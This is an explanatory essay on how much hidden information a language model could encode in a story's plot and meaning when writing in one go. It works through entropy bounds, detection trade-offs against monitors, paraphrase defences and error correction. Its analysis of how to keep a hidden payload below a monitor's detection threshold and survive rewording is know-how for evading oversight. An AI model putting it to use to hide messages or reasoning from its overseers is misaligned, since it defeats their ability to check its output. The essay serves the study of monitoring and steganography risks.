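# How much hidden meaning a language model can put into a text it writes in one go

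## What does it mean to hide a message in a story's meaning?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent-looking, so that an onlooker does not suspect a message exists. When the message is hidden in a piece of writing, that writing is called the cover text, and the hidden message is called the payload. Cryptography makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, which can be poor protection. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson gave the example of enciphered messages between a soldier and a hostile government, which would incriminate the soldier even if nobody could read them.

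Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on request, so they can write cover texts. They can hide information in a text's wording or in its meaning. In a story, the choices of setting, characters and plot could each carry part of a message. AI developers read what their models write partly to check on them, so it matters how much a model can hide this way when it writes a story straight through without preparation.

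### The prisoners and the warden

Most accounts of steganography start from a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them, so the letters must carry the plan while looking harmless to him. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls the sender Alice, the receiver Bob and the warden Eve. In its version, Eve blocks the exchange and punishes both prisoners if anything looks suspicious.

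Simmons had a more realistic case in mind. According to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report the number of missiles but not their locations, and each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly send within the permitted data.

Yan and colleagues write the arrangement as three procedures. One generates a key $K$, which Alice and Bob share. The second takes the key, the payload $m$ and the history $H$ of the exchange so far, and returns an innocent-looking text $s$. The third recovers the payload:

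$$\mathrm{Embed}(K, m, H) = s, \qquad \mathrm{Extract}(K, s, H) = m$$

Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the general method and lacks only the key. For a message hidden in a story's meaning, the key is an agreement about what the elements of the story stand for.

A passive warden reads the letters and either passes or blocks them, while an active warden changes them. American postal censors did the latter during the Second World War, and Anderson repeats the story of one who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word had evidently mattered to somebody, and the censor had removed it without changing the news. For language models, the warden is a monitor, meaning a person or another model that checks the output for hidden or harmful content.

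### Wording and meaning

Here is the beginning of a story:

> The ferry reached the island after dark. Marta carried her brother's cello up the harbour steps, and the customs officer looked the other way.

Token-level encoding hides a message in a text's wording, spelling, formatting or selection of individual tokens (the small units in which a model writes). It could use the choice of "reached" over "got to", the comma, or the first letters of the words. Semantic-level encoding hides the message in the story's meaning, so it would use the island, the cello, the absent brother and the official who looks away.

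Now suppose an active warden rewrites the passage:

> The boat reached the island at night. Marta carried her brother's cello up the steps from the harbour. The customs man pretended not to see her.

A faithful rewording of a story changes almost every choice of wording but keeps every choice about the story itself. Rewording is therefore a practical way to test whether a message is hidden at the semantic level, where it survives the change, or at the token level, where the change destroys it.

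The line between wording and meaning is sometimes blurry. An early forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, lists "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" as ways to express roughly the same thing, and argues that the choice between them leaves room for hidden information. One commenter objected that people do read something into such differences, such as a mood. Whether the difference between a grumbling stomach and a wish for a snack belongs to the wording or to the meaning depends on how strict the rewriter is about what counts as the same meaning.

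Another commenter thought it would be easier to hide information in a text's ideas than in its grammar. The argument concerns a model being trained with a reward for solving some task and a penalty for departing from its usual way of writing. Language models can predict grammar much more confidently than ideas, so odd grammar would be penalized more than an unexpected idea. Useful hidden information should therefore appear in the ideas first. The reply was that only experiments could settle the question, and the thread contains none.

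Most published methods nevertheless work at the token level. Yan and colleagues review 148 of them. The older ones alter an existing text by adjusting its spaces or punctuation, swapping in synonyms or restructuring sentences. The newer ones have a language model generate the cover text from scratch, and most of these use the model only as a source of probabilities for the next token. A separate program then picks tokens that encode the payload. Because the program, not the model, hides the message, this literature's impressive results are little evidence of what a model could hide in a plot by itself.

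### The letters about dolls

People were hiding messages in meaning long before language models existed. In the first half of 1942, Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York, sent five letters about dolls to an address in Buenos Aires, forging signatures she had copied from her customers' correspondence. According to *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, the FBI's account of the case, one letter mentioned three "Old English dolls" that the writer had left at a "wonderful doll hospital" for repairs. The FBI's cryptographers concluded that the dolls probably stood for three warships and the hospital for a shipyard.

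Another letter began, "I just secured a lovely Siamese Temple Dancer, it had been damaged". The dancer was now mended, but the writer could not find a mate for it and was dressing up an ordinary doll as a second one. The cryptographers read this as a torpedoed aircraft carrier that had been repaired and an ordinary warship being converted into a second carrier. The carrier Saratoga had left Puget Sound a few days before the letter's date. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* describes a letter in which an old fisherman doll with a net over his back stood for an aircraft carrier behind an anti-submarine net, an old woman carrying wood stood for a battleship with a wooden deck, and a little boy stood for a destroyer.

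The FBI called this an "open code", in which ordinary words stand for other things by prior agreement. Dickinson said a Japanese naval attaché had delivered the code, instructions and $25,000 to the shop in November 1941.

Most of the content would have passed the rewording test. A censor who changed "three Old English dolls" to "three antique dolls from England" would still have passed on the news of three warships. But one letter mentioned a Mr. Shaw, who had been ill and would soon be back at work, and the same sentence contained the odd phrase "Distroyed YOUR". The destroyer Shaw had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor and was then under repair. A censor who corrected the spelling would have removed the hint at "destroyer" but kept the recovering Mr. Shaw, so even this code depended partly on exact wording.

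The doll code also relied heavily on resemblance. A damaged doll is rather like a damaged ship, and a doll hospital is like a shipyard. This made it easy to write coherent letters, but it also let the cryptographers guess the meaning without the codebook, and they could check their guesses against naval records. An arbitrary code would have been much harder to guess, but also much harder to turn into a sensible letter about dolls. The same trade-off applies when a language model hides a message in a story.

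Dickinson's scheme failed for more ordinary reasons. Wartime censors stopped one letter because its contents seemed unusual, and the other four came back to their supposed senders marked "Address Unknown". The FBI then matched the typing to Dickinson's typewriter and to hotel typewriters along her route, and traced some of her banknotes to Japanese official sources. In 1944 she pleaded guilty to violating the censorship laws and received the maximum sentence of ten years and a $10,000 fine.

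### One forward pass produces one token

Dickinson could spend an evening on a letter, compare it with the code and retype it. Knowing how a language model writes helps us see what it can do instead.

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token it runs once through its layers of computation, and this run is a forward pass. The input is the whole text so far, meaning the user's prompt and everything the model has already written. The output is a score $l_i$ for every token $i$ in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

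$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A story of 600 tokens therefore takes about 600 forward passes, each with the words already written as input. When the model produces "customs" in the story about Marta, for example, its input includes the ferry and the cello. The scores depend only on the text so far and the model's fixed internal settings, so any plan that guides a later word must be derivable from the text before that word.

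Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A model uses it like scratch paper, writing down an intermediate result in a few tokens that it can read in every later pass. "No-CoT" means that the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

Researchers often say "single forward pass" when they mean without chain of thought (no-CoT). *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a forum post about maths problems that models must answer immediately with a number, treats the two phrases as equivalent. They nearly are for a short number, because each token takes one pass and the answer is only a token or a few. In *NEST*, a study of whether models can conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking answers, Karpov (2026) states that a model must compute a hidden result and fit it into a coherent cover text "in a single forward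 pass". But one of the study's tasks requires a sentence for every hidden digit, with up to fifty digits. At twenty tokens a sentence, fifty sentences take about a thousand passes.

Karpov's phrase makes sense if it means that the same pass often has to serve both the cover text and the hidden task. Taken literally, it can mislead, because the limit on what a model can compute in one pass applies only to one token. A model writes a story over hundreds of passes, and the later ones can build on whatever the earlier ones put into the words.

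### Writing in one go

The condition that matters for a story is that the model writes it in one go, token by token, with no notes, drafts, checking or second attempts. This rules out a chain of thought, an outline and any revision. The model cannot decode the finished story and repair its mistakes, and no one, including the model, can produce twenty stories and keep the one whose plot happens to fit the payload.

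Anderson describes a sender, Alice, who writes a letter with the help of a program. The program uses a secret key to calculate one bit from each sentence. If the bit is wrong, the program beeps and Alice rewrites the sentence. This happens at about every other sentence. Alice needs hardly any skill at encoding, because she can keep rewriting a sentence until its bit is right. If she wrote in one go, without this help, she would have to calculate each bit in her head and get the sentence right the first time.

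The model still has its training, the prompt (including any code it contains) and the words it has already written. Many current models reason before they answer unless a setting prevents it, so experimenters have to make sure they don't. Karpov switched reasoning off where the developer allowed it, and left out Google's Gemini models because their reasoning could not be reliably switched off.

### Four things that people confuse

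The mildest way for information to get into a story is semantic leakage, the unintended influence of something in the prompt on the themes of the output. The term comes from *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), whose title refers to an example in which the prompt mentions that a man likes yellow and the model has him drive a school bus. *Guilt by Association* (2026) measures this effect by comparing what a model writes with and without a concept in the prompt, such as someone liking koalas. Each pair of texts scores 1 if the one written with the concept is closer in meaning to the concept than the other, 0 if it is further away, and a half if they tie. Every model averaged above 50%, the score expected by chance, even when the prompt attributed the concept to one person and asked about another.

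A model can still leak a secret into a story when told not to, even with no code and no intended receiver. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a story. One model, given the secret "violin", never used the word but described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

Steganographic messaging needs both. The model hides information that it was given or already knows, and someone with the key recovers it. Dickinson's letters were of this kind, and so is Karpov's digit task, in which the model receives a sequence of numbers and only has to embed it. Karpov treats this as a minimum requirement for harder tasks, since a model that cannot hide a sequence it is given will not be able to hide one it must first work out.

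Steganographic reasoning is more ambitious, because the model uses hidden content in the cover text as working memory for a calculation. An early detail of the story might stand for an intermediate result, which the same model reads in a later pass to finish a sum that the story never mentions. Karpov's criterion is that the hidden calculation has to depend on the tokens that carry this content, so a paraphrase might destroy it. A model that silently solves the problem and writes an unrelated story around the answer doesn't meet this criterion, because it hides its reasoning without using the story to reason.

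The term "encoded reasoning" causes the most confusion. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a forum post that proposes a common vocabulary, uses it both for a chain of thought in a code the monitor cannot crack and for extra information hidden in text that looks readable. Only the second is steganography. When a model reasons in an obvious cipher, an invented language or a mix of several human ones, the monitor may not understand it but can see that something is odd and stop the model for that reason alone, as with the soldier's enciphered letters. The post argues that people should stop calling such unfamiliar language "steganography". It also divides steganography proper into lexical and semantic kinds, which is nearly the same as the distinction between token-level and semantic-level encoding.

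### A private code or a slant

A text can influence its reader without containing a code. For example, if a reference letter praises only a candidate's punctuality, an attentive reader will infer that the writer doesn't think much of the candidate. Karpov calls this dog-whistling when a model does it to get past a monitor, and mentions a loan-application experiment in which a model learned to write more doubtfully about an English applicant. Karpov distinguishes dog-whistling from steganography because the text is legible and contains no hidden message.

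You can tell a private code from a slant by giving the text to two equally able readers, only one of whom has the key. Whatever more the reader with the key gets out of the text is the steganographic gap, and if there is no gap, the text has a slant. The leaked secrets in Holtzman and West's experiment count as a slant, since other models could often match a story to its secret without a key. The doll letters fall somewhere in between, because a reader in Tokyo with the attaché's code would have understood them at once, but the FBI's cryptographers pieced together much of their meaning without it.

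A gloomy story may well convey that something is wrong, but a monitor can notice the gloom as easily as the intended receiver can. Any count of hidden information should therefore include only what the receiver needs the key to learn.

### What limits the message

Three things could limit how much a model can hide in a story. One is the text itself, which contains a finite number of choices that could go either way without seeming strange. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. A channel's capacity is the most bits it can carry reliably under stated conditions on detection and rewriting.

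A model writing in one go also has to find a story that fits the payload as it writes, using only what it can work out between one word and the next. Dickinson had only a few ships to report at a time and could take her time choosing the dolls. A model with forty facts to place might have plenty of room for them in principle and still be unable to find a plot that fits them all.

The last limit is how much of the message survives a monitor. The message fails if the story is so contrived that the monitor blocks it, or if a rewrite removes the details that carried the message. These limits also affect one another. A message that nearly fills the available room leaves the model fewer ways to keep the plot natural, and an unnatural plot is what made a censor suspicious of a letter about a doll hospital.

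## How many bits can a story's high-level choices hold?

Suppose a story could be set on an island, in a city, on a farm or in a desert, and a reader would find all four equally likely. The setting can then carry two bits, because a receiver with the key can use it to identify which of four messages the sender meant. If the sender's stories are nearly always set on islands, the setting carries less. For it to carry two bits, each setting would have to appear a quarter of the time, and somebody might notice the unusual number of deserts.

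Entropy puts a number on this. For a choice $X$ whose options $x$ have probabilities $P(x)$, the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

The term $-\log_2 P(x)$ measures how surprising an option is. An option with probability 1/2 carries one bit, and an option with probability 1/10 carries about 3.3 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by each option's probability. If the island has probability 0.7 and the other three settings have 0.1 each, the island carries about half a bit and each of the others carries about 3.3 bits. The other three together come up only three times in ten, so the average is 1.36 bits.

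Ten independent choices of this kind hold about 13.6 bits, compared with 20 bits if all four options were equally likely every time. The probabilities and the number of choices are illustrative.

### Splitting a text's entropy

Let $T$ be the full text of a story and $M$ its meaning, which here is everything that a faithful rewording would keep. As long as each text has only one meaning, the entropy of the text splits exactly in two:

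$$H(T) = H(M) + H(T \mid M)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about what the story says. The second is the uncertainty about its exact words that remains once you know what it says. Semantic-level encoding can use only the first part.

Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts, and estimated from their guesses that printed English carries about 1 bit per character. A 500-word story has about 2,800 characters, counting spaces, so it holds roughly 2,800 bits. Twenty bits of plot would be less than one per cent of that. Token-level methods have far more room. In *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2026) used one to hide a whole text inside a different, plausible text of the same length.

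The plot is only part of a story's meaning. A faithful rewording also keeps details such as the cello, the harbour steps and the time of day. In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, Sivan and Tsodyks (2024) tried to measure the information in all of this meaning. They took 20 true stories that people had told an interviewer, many of them about danger or death, and used a language model to calculate how improbable each clause was, given the clauses before it. Then they repeated the calculation with a reworded version of the whole story placed in front. The reworded version already supplies the meaning, so any improbability that remains must come from the wording. The difference between the two results is the information in the meaning.

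In a story about a boy scout who gets a cramp during a race and yells for help, one clause carried 14.0 bits of wording and 11.2 bits of meaning, or 25.2 bits in total. Across all the stories, clauses averaged about 45 characters and about 40 bits, roughly half of it meaning. At those averages, a 500-word story would have about 62 clauses and some 1,200 bits of meaning.

I'd be wrong to treat that figure as precise.

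The estimate of 1,200 bits is rough and probably high for a language model. A few clauses were assigned negative information, which is impossible, and three that people could guess on the first attempt still scored between 10 and 12 bits. A rewording that reuses a phrase from the original reveals some of the wording, which makes the share of meaning look larger. The estimate also comes from people's own stories, which vary more than a model's do.

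Small details, such as who carries what up which steps, account for the difference between 1,200 bits and 20. A sender can use more or fewer of these details depending on how the rewriter works. Rewording the story sentence by sentence preserves nearly all of them, but summarizing the plot and writing a new story from the summary preserves only the high-level choices.

### Why the meaning sets a cap

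Suppose a model hides a payload $E$ purely in the meaning of its stories, and does it so well that the stories have exactly the same mix of meanings as its innocent ones. The receiver has the key $K$ and reads the meaning $M$. What the receiver can learn about the payload is the mutual information between $E$ and $M$, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It obeys

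$$I(E; M \mid K) \le H(M \mid K) \le H(M)$$

On average, a story's high-level choices can't give the receiver more information than their entropy, $H(M)$. Because the mix of meanings is unchanged, $H(M)$ is the same as for the model's ordinary stories. If the plots of those stories have 13.6 bits of entropy, a plot can carry at most 13.6 bits on average, whatever the code. This limit ignores how hard it is to find a story that fits the payload.

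The 13.6-bit cap applies to the average over many stories. One story may carry more if its payload selects several rare options at once, such as a desert, a widow and a shipwreck, but other stories then have to use the common options and carry less.

If the user asks for a story about a cellist on an island, the setting and main character carry no hidden information, because the prompt already specifies them. The relevant entropy is therefore that of the story's high-level choices given the prompt.

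### How much suspicion is tolerable?

A sender may accept some risk of detection in exchange for more room. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, set out the standard way to measure that risk, which dates from a 1998 version of the same work. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of innocent texts and $P_S$ the distribution of texts with a hidden message. The scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if

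$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)} \le \varepsilon$$

The relative entropy $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls this case perfectly secure, and the monitor can then do no better than guess. When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, it limits how well any monitor can do. For example, a monitor that never accuses an innocent writer must miss a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 1/2 when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

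The ten plot choices show the trade-off. Innocent stories use the usual option 70% of the time. A sender can hide more bits by using it less often and using the other three equally often. Suppose the monitor knows the usual options and flags any story that uses four or fewer of them.

| Use of the usual option | Bits in ten choices | $D$ for the whole story | Stories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
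| 70% (innocent) | 13.6 | 0 | 5% |
| 60% | 16.0 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 25% | 20.0 | 6.4 | 92% |

Going from 70% to 60% adds about two and a half bits, and the monitor still misses most of the stories. At 20 bits, the monitor detects the sender almost every time.

Even the small change becomes obvious if the model repeats it across many stories. In a hundred innocent stories, the monitor would expect the usual option about 700 times in 1,000 choices. A count of only 600 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The same effect appears in Cachin's treatment of repeated messages, where the chance of escaping detection can shrink exponentially with the number of messages, at a rate that depends on $\varepsilon$. A sender who plans to write many stories therefore has to stay much closer to the original cap than a sender who needs only one.

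*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) defines capacity as the highest rate that keeps both detectability and errors in reading the message within chosen limits.

The definition also assumes that the monitor knows the distribution of innocent texts. Nobody has a list of all possible plots with their probabilities, so a real monitor is weaker than Cachin's. But a monitor with access to the model can give it the same prompt a thousand times to see what it usually writes.

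Cachin warns about choosing the wrong baseline. A message encrypted with a perfectly random key looks exactly like random bits, so it's perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send each other random bits. But no warden would let them do that. Similarly, a plot may be ordinary for novels in general and still be very odd for this model and this prompt.

### A text as a tree

It would help to know how a text's entropy is divided between its large-scale and small-scale choices. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues come closest to measuring this in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026). They had a language model cut a story into a few pieces that each make sense on their own, then cut each piece again, and so on. The result is a tree with the whole story at the top, episodes and sentences in between, and single tokens at the bottom.

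To calculate the entropy of such trees, they replaced the sensible cuts with random ones. There are

$$Z_K(n) = \binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$$

ways to cut $n$ tokens into $K$ pieces, if pieces may be empty, and the model treats them all as equally likely. Three tokens can go into two pieces in four ways, for example: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The first cut contributes $\log Z_K(n)$ to the entropy, and every later cut adds its own term. For long texts, the total grows in proportion to the length.

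With $K = 4$, the random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Zhong and colleagues also measured how predictable 925 stories from Reddit were to a language model, and got 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, both figures are close to Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character.

The match is more impressive because they chose $K$ to best reproduce the sizes of the pieces in the real trees, not to produce the match. The best value was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured entropy of the texts rose in the same order.

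The entropy of a random tree can be divided exactly by level. A story of 600 tokens can first be cut into four pieces in about 36 million ways, which gives 25 bits. The four cuts on the next level add at most 77 bits in total. The whole tree has about 2,160 bits, so the top two levels hold less than five per cent of it.

The 25 bits describe how long each of the four parts is, to the exact token, but not what happens in them. They therefore don't measure how much information the plot holds. A story about Marta's ferry and a story about an astronaut could have identical trees. Zhong and colleagues note that their theory doesn't explicitly include word choice, grammar or knowledge of the world, and that the match is not a complete breakdown of a text's entropy.

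The match also seems too close, and random trees probably overstate the entropy of real ones. If the text determines the tree, the entropy of the text is the entropy of the tree plus the uncertainty about the words that remains once the tree is known. If the text and the tree had equal entropy, no uncertainty would remain, and the lengths of the pieces would be enough to reconstruct the words, which is hard to believe. The study's own comparison also suggests that random trees overstate the entropy. In 100 Reddit stories, the sensible cuts isolated 61% of the clauses exactly, while random cuts isolated only 2%. Real cuts follow grammar and sense, so they have less freedom than the formula assumes.

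The study therefore makes it plausible that most of a text's unpredictability is in its smaller pieces, but it doesn't give a value for $H(M)$.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Measurements of what models write are more useful here. They show that an option can realistically have a probability of 0.5 or 0.7.

In Franz Kafka's short story *Give It Up!*, a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of the story's beginning. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman sent the man down the second street on the left, and in 18 down the second on the right. If we count the other 32 as a single option, the policeman's answer has an entropy of about 1.5 bits.

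Xu and colleagues then built a general score for how surprising a plot is. For each segment of a story, they had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each of several earlier points and measured the share $p$ that contained a similar development. The surprise is $-\log p$, as in the formula for entropy, and the score is its average over the starting points. Human stories scored well above those by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. When the researchers had ten human stories paraphrased, the score fell by only 4% on average, while a standard measure of how surprising the words were fell by 15%. This suggests that the score depends mostly on meaning, which is what matters for semantic-level encoding.

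Newer models repeat themselves too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small current models with simple requests such as "Write a story." The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. In total, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words.

A lighthouse appears in about half of all stories, so its presence or absence carries almost exactly one bit, the most a yes-or-no choice can carry. But a location this common reduces how much the choice among all locations can carry. Hamilton and Mimno found 247 location words that recurred across the models. If each story had one main location and all 247 were equally likely, the location would carry 7.9 bits. If the lighthouse is the main location in 51.2% of stories, the location carries at most 4.9 bits, and less in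 practice because the other locations aren't equally common either.

The choices also depend on one another. Somebody has to look after the lighthouse, so the main character is often a keeper. If every keeper in these stories lived in a lighthouse, then knowing about the lighthouse would leave only about 0.17 bits in the question of whether there is a keeper, instead of nearly a full bit. In general,

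$$H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y \mid X) \le H(X) + H(Y)$$

Ten plot choices that look separate may therefore hold much less than ten times the entropy of one. I assumed the choices were independent when I gave the illustrative figure of 13.6 bits.

Coherent stories rarely allow that, since a good plot is one in which later events follow from earlier ones.

Names may hold more bits than plots do. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters from the same model have the same name. With ordinary prompting, it was 7.3% on average. Fourteen equally common names would give about the same figure, so a name can hold at least about 3.8 bits. When the researchers banned the most common names, other names became common instead. A separate program that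 counted the names and chose among the model's suggestions reduced the figure to 0.4%, but a model writing in one go has no such program. A monitor can also easily remove a message hidden in names, since replacing Elias with Peter throughout leaves the story intact.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people with stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, all written from the same prompts. An automatic judge took one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. For most of the models, it picked another story by the same model 80 to 90% of the time. For stories by people, it picked another human story 30.8% of the time. These percentages can't be converted into bits, because they measure only which stories are more alike, but they suggest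 that $H(M)$ is smaller for the models than for people.

D K and Hatzel also tried to make the stories more varied by showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible, but this helped only a little. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, also helped only a little, except in one model at an early stage of its training. More randomness in choosing tokens can evidently vary the wording without changing the plot much.

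Two other studies also find that model-written stories develop in similar ways. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), nearly all the model-written continuations of a Chinese story followed the same sequence of plot functions. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that models resolve their characters' stories more often than human writers do, so the choice of whether to leave an ending open also carries less information than it could.

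This predictability shrinks the channel, because a story with a hidden message has to look like one the model would ordinarily write. A model that usually writes about Elias and his lighthouse can write a story with a desert, a tax inspector and an unresolved ending, but doing so often would attract attention, as it wouldn't for a human novelist. However, the measurements come mostly from short, open prompts, and an unusual prompt may well produce less predictable plots.

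### What errors cost

So far we have assumed that the receiver reads every choice correctly. In practice, the model may fail to include the intended detail, the receiver may mistake a village for a farm, or a rewrite may make the two harder to tell apart.

Consider a yes-or-no choice that the receiver gets wrong with probability $p$, whichever answer the sender intended. Before reading, the receiver has one bit of uncertainty. After reading, some uncertainty remains, because the answer may be wrong. It amounts to

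$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so each choice carries $1 - H(p)$ bits. With no errors this is a full bit. At an error rate of 5% it is 0.71 bits, at 10% it is 0.53 and at 20% only 0.28. At 50% it is zero, because the receiver might as well toss a coin. An error rate of 10% thus costs almost half the capacity, which may seem a lot, but the receiver doesn't know which tenth of the answers to distrust.

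Twenty yes-or-no choices, each with a 10% chance of error, have a capacity of 10.6 bits. If the sender uses them to send 20 bits, all 20 arrive correctly only 12% of the time. To do better, the sender has to use some of the choices for error correction, which is extra information that lets the receiver detect and repair mistakes.

The simplest method is to send every bit three times and take the majority value. This reduces the error rate per bit from 10% to 2.8%, but twenty choices then carry only six bits, with two choices left over. All six bits arrive correctly about 84% of the time. Sending each bit five times raises this to about 97%, but leaves room for only four bits. Better codes waste less, but they approach the full 10.6 bits only when they spread a message over many choices, and a 500-word story doesn't have many plot choices.

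## Why does writing without drafts make hiding harder?

Those figures don't include the work of finding a story that contains the right choices and still reads like an ordinary story. A model writing in one go has to find such a story on its first attempt.

### Trying until a text fits

The simplest way to find such a text takes no skill at writing. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) analyses it mathematically. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which defines a function that turns any text into $b$ bits that look random to anyone without the key. The sender takes innocent texts from the usual source, one at a time, until the bits of one match the payload, and sends that text. The receiver applies the same function to it to get the payload.

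In Anderson's example, Alice uses this method to hide one bit per sentence, and her program beeps at every wrong sentence. The method is hard to detect because the source could have produced any of these texts anyway, and the function selects among them without regard to their content.

The drawback is that each text has only a $1/2^b$ chance of matching a $b$-bit message, so the sender needs about $2^b$ attempts on average. Ten bits take about 1,000 attempts and 20 bits about a million. A sender who can write only twenty stories can expect to hide about four bits, and a sender with a single attempt hides nothing, because the bits in that one text are random.

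Hiding the message in small pieces takes far fewer attempts. If each of 20 sentences carries one bit, the sender needs about two attempts per sentence, or 40 in total. *SemStamp* (2023) uses the same idea to watermark text, or mark it as the work of a particular model. A program regenerates each sentence until its meaning, represented as a list of numbers, falls in an allowed region.

However, redrawing a sentence is still a second attempt. Hopper and colleagues assume that the sender can rewind the source and have it continue again from the same point. An outside program can do this with a language model by restoring the earlier text and running the model again, but the model can't rewind itself in the middle of a story.

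### Why the lower bound doesn't apply

No other method can do much better if the sender knows almost nothing about the source and can only draw texts from it. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proved that hiding $w$ bits in each text takes at least $c \cdot 2^w$ draws per text on average. The constant $c$ approaches $1/(2e)$, or about 0.18, as the method approaches perfect security and reliability. Hiding 20 bits in one story would take at least about 190,000 draws on average.

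After $N$ draws, the sender has at most $N$ different texts to choose from, and the receiver reads one message from each. There are $2^w$ possible messages, so if $N$ is much smaller than $2^w$, the sender has no suitable text for most of them.

The sender could try to get around this by inventing a text instead of drawing one. To rule that out, Dedić and colleagues construct sources that produce only a random-looking subset of all possible texts. A sender who has seen a few of these texts can't guess another, and a monitor who knows the subset will notice a wrong guess.

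This second step fails for a language model that writes stories. If the payload calls for a desert, the model can write a good story about a tax inspector in a desert without having sampled one before. It computes a probability for every possible next token, so it has far more information about the source than someone who can only collect samples. Dedić and colleagues limit their result to "black-box" senders, who have only samples and a measure of how varied the source is, and they note that other methods "can be much more efficient".

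A model would need a million drafts to hide 20 bits if it searched blindly. A model that can choose its next word doesn't have to search that way, so the number of drafts doesn't rule out hiding 20 bits in one go.

### Three choices in a story

How much the model gains from steering depends on the code. Suppose the story about Marta contains three two-way choices, in this order: she travels alone or with a friend, the crossing is stormy or calm, and the cello is lost or arrives safely. Suppose also, for illustration, that in the model's innocent stories the first two choices are independent and each goes either way half the time, while the cello is lost in 90% of stormy crossings and 10% of calm ones.

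In a separate code, each choice carries its own bit. The model could put one bit in Marta's company and another in the weather, then end the story in the usual way for that weather. It reads each bit from the payload when it reaches the choice, so it doesn't have to plan ahead. If the payload looks like random bits, these stories have exactly the same mix of plots as stories with no hidden message.

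The model could also put a third bit in the cello's fate. This still takes no look-ahead, but the cello would now survive half of all storms, so half of the stories would have an unlikely ending, compared with 10% of innocent ones. This code puts 3 bits in three choices that hold only 2.47 bits of entropy. Extra drafts wouldn't help, because the payload dictates all three choices.

In a joint code, the payload depends on a combination of choices. Suppose the receiver counts how many of three things happen in a story: Marta travels alone, a storm hits, and the cello is lost. An even count means 0 and an odd count means 1, so the whole story carries one bit.

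Suppose the payload is 0. A model that doesn't look ahead makes the first two choices as usual, then chooses what happens to the cello so that the count is even. This always encodes the payload, but when Marta travels alone, the count is even only if the cello survives a storm or disappears on a calm sea. She travels alone half the time, so half of the stories again have an unlikely ending.

A model that looks ahead can avoid this by giving Marta a friend in 90% of the stories with payload 0 and sending her alone in 90% of those with payload 1. Unlikely endings then make up 10% of the stories, the same share as in stories without a payload. Over many random payloads, she still travels alone half the time.

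The general rule is to multiply the usual probability of each next token by the chance that the story can still meet the hidden condition:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, \alpha) \propto P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) \cdot P(\alpha \mid x_{1:t+1})$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the next token and $\alpha$ is the condition. The last factor is the probability that an ordinary continuation satisfies the condition. For the payload 0, travelling alone gets $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and travelling with a friend gets $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.1 and 0.9.

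If a writer enforces the condition but leaves out the last factor, each step looks reasonable, but the text as a whole may not. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes such texts as "locally likely rather than globally likely".

Sometimes the last choice can correct the count without skewing the model's usual choices. If the cello were lost half the time in any weather, the model could ignore the payload until the end and then choose the fate that makes the count right. This also works for a payload of $b$ bits, as long as the remaining choices can hold $b$ bits and the model can work out which options it needs. But those last choices then contain the whole message, so the earlier ones add no capacity.

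A story also allows a kind of repair that spelling and word choice don't. The model can't delete the sentence in which Marta boards alone, but it can reveal later that a friend was already below deck. Too many such twists would look suspicious.

### How hard is it to look ahead?

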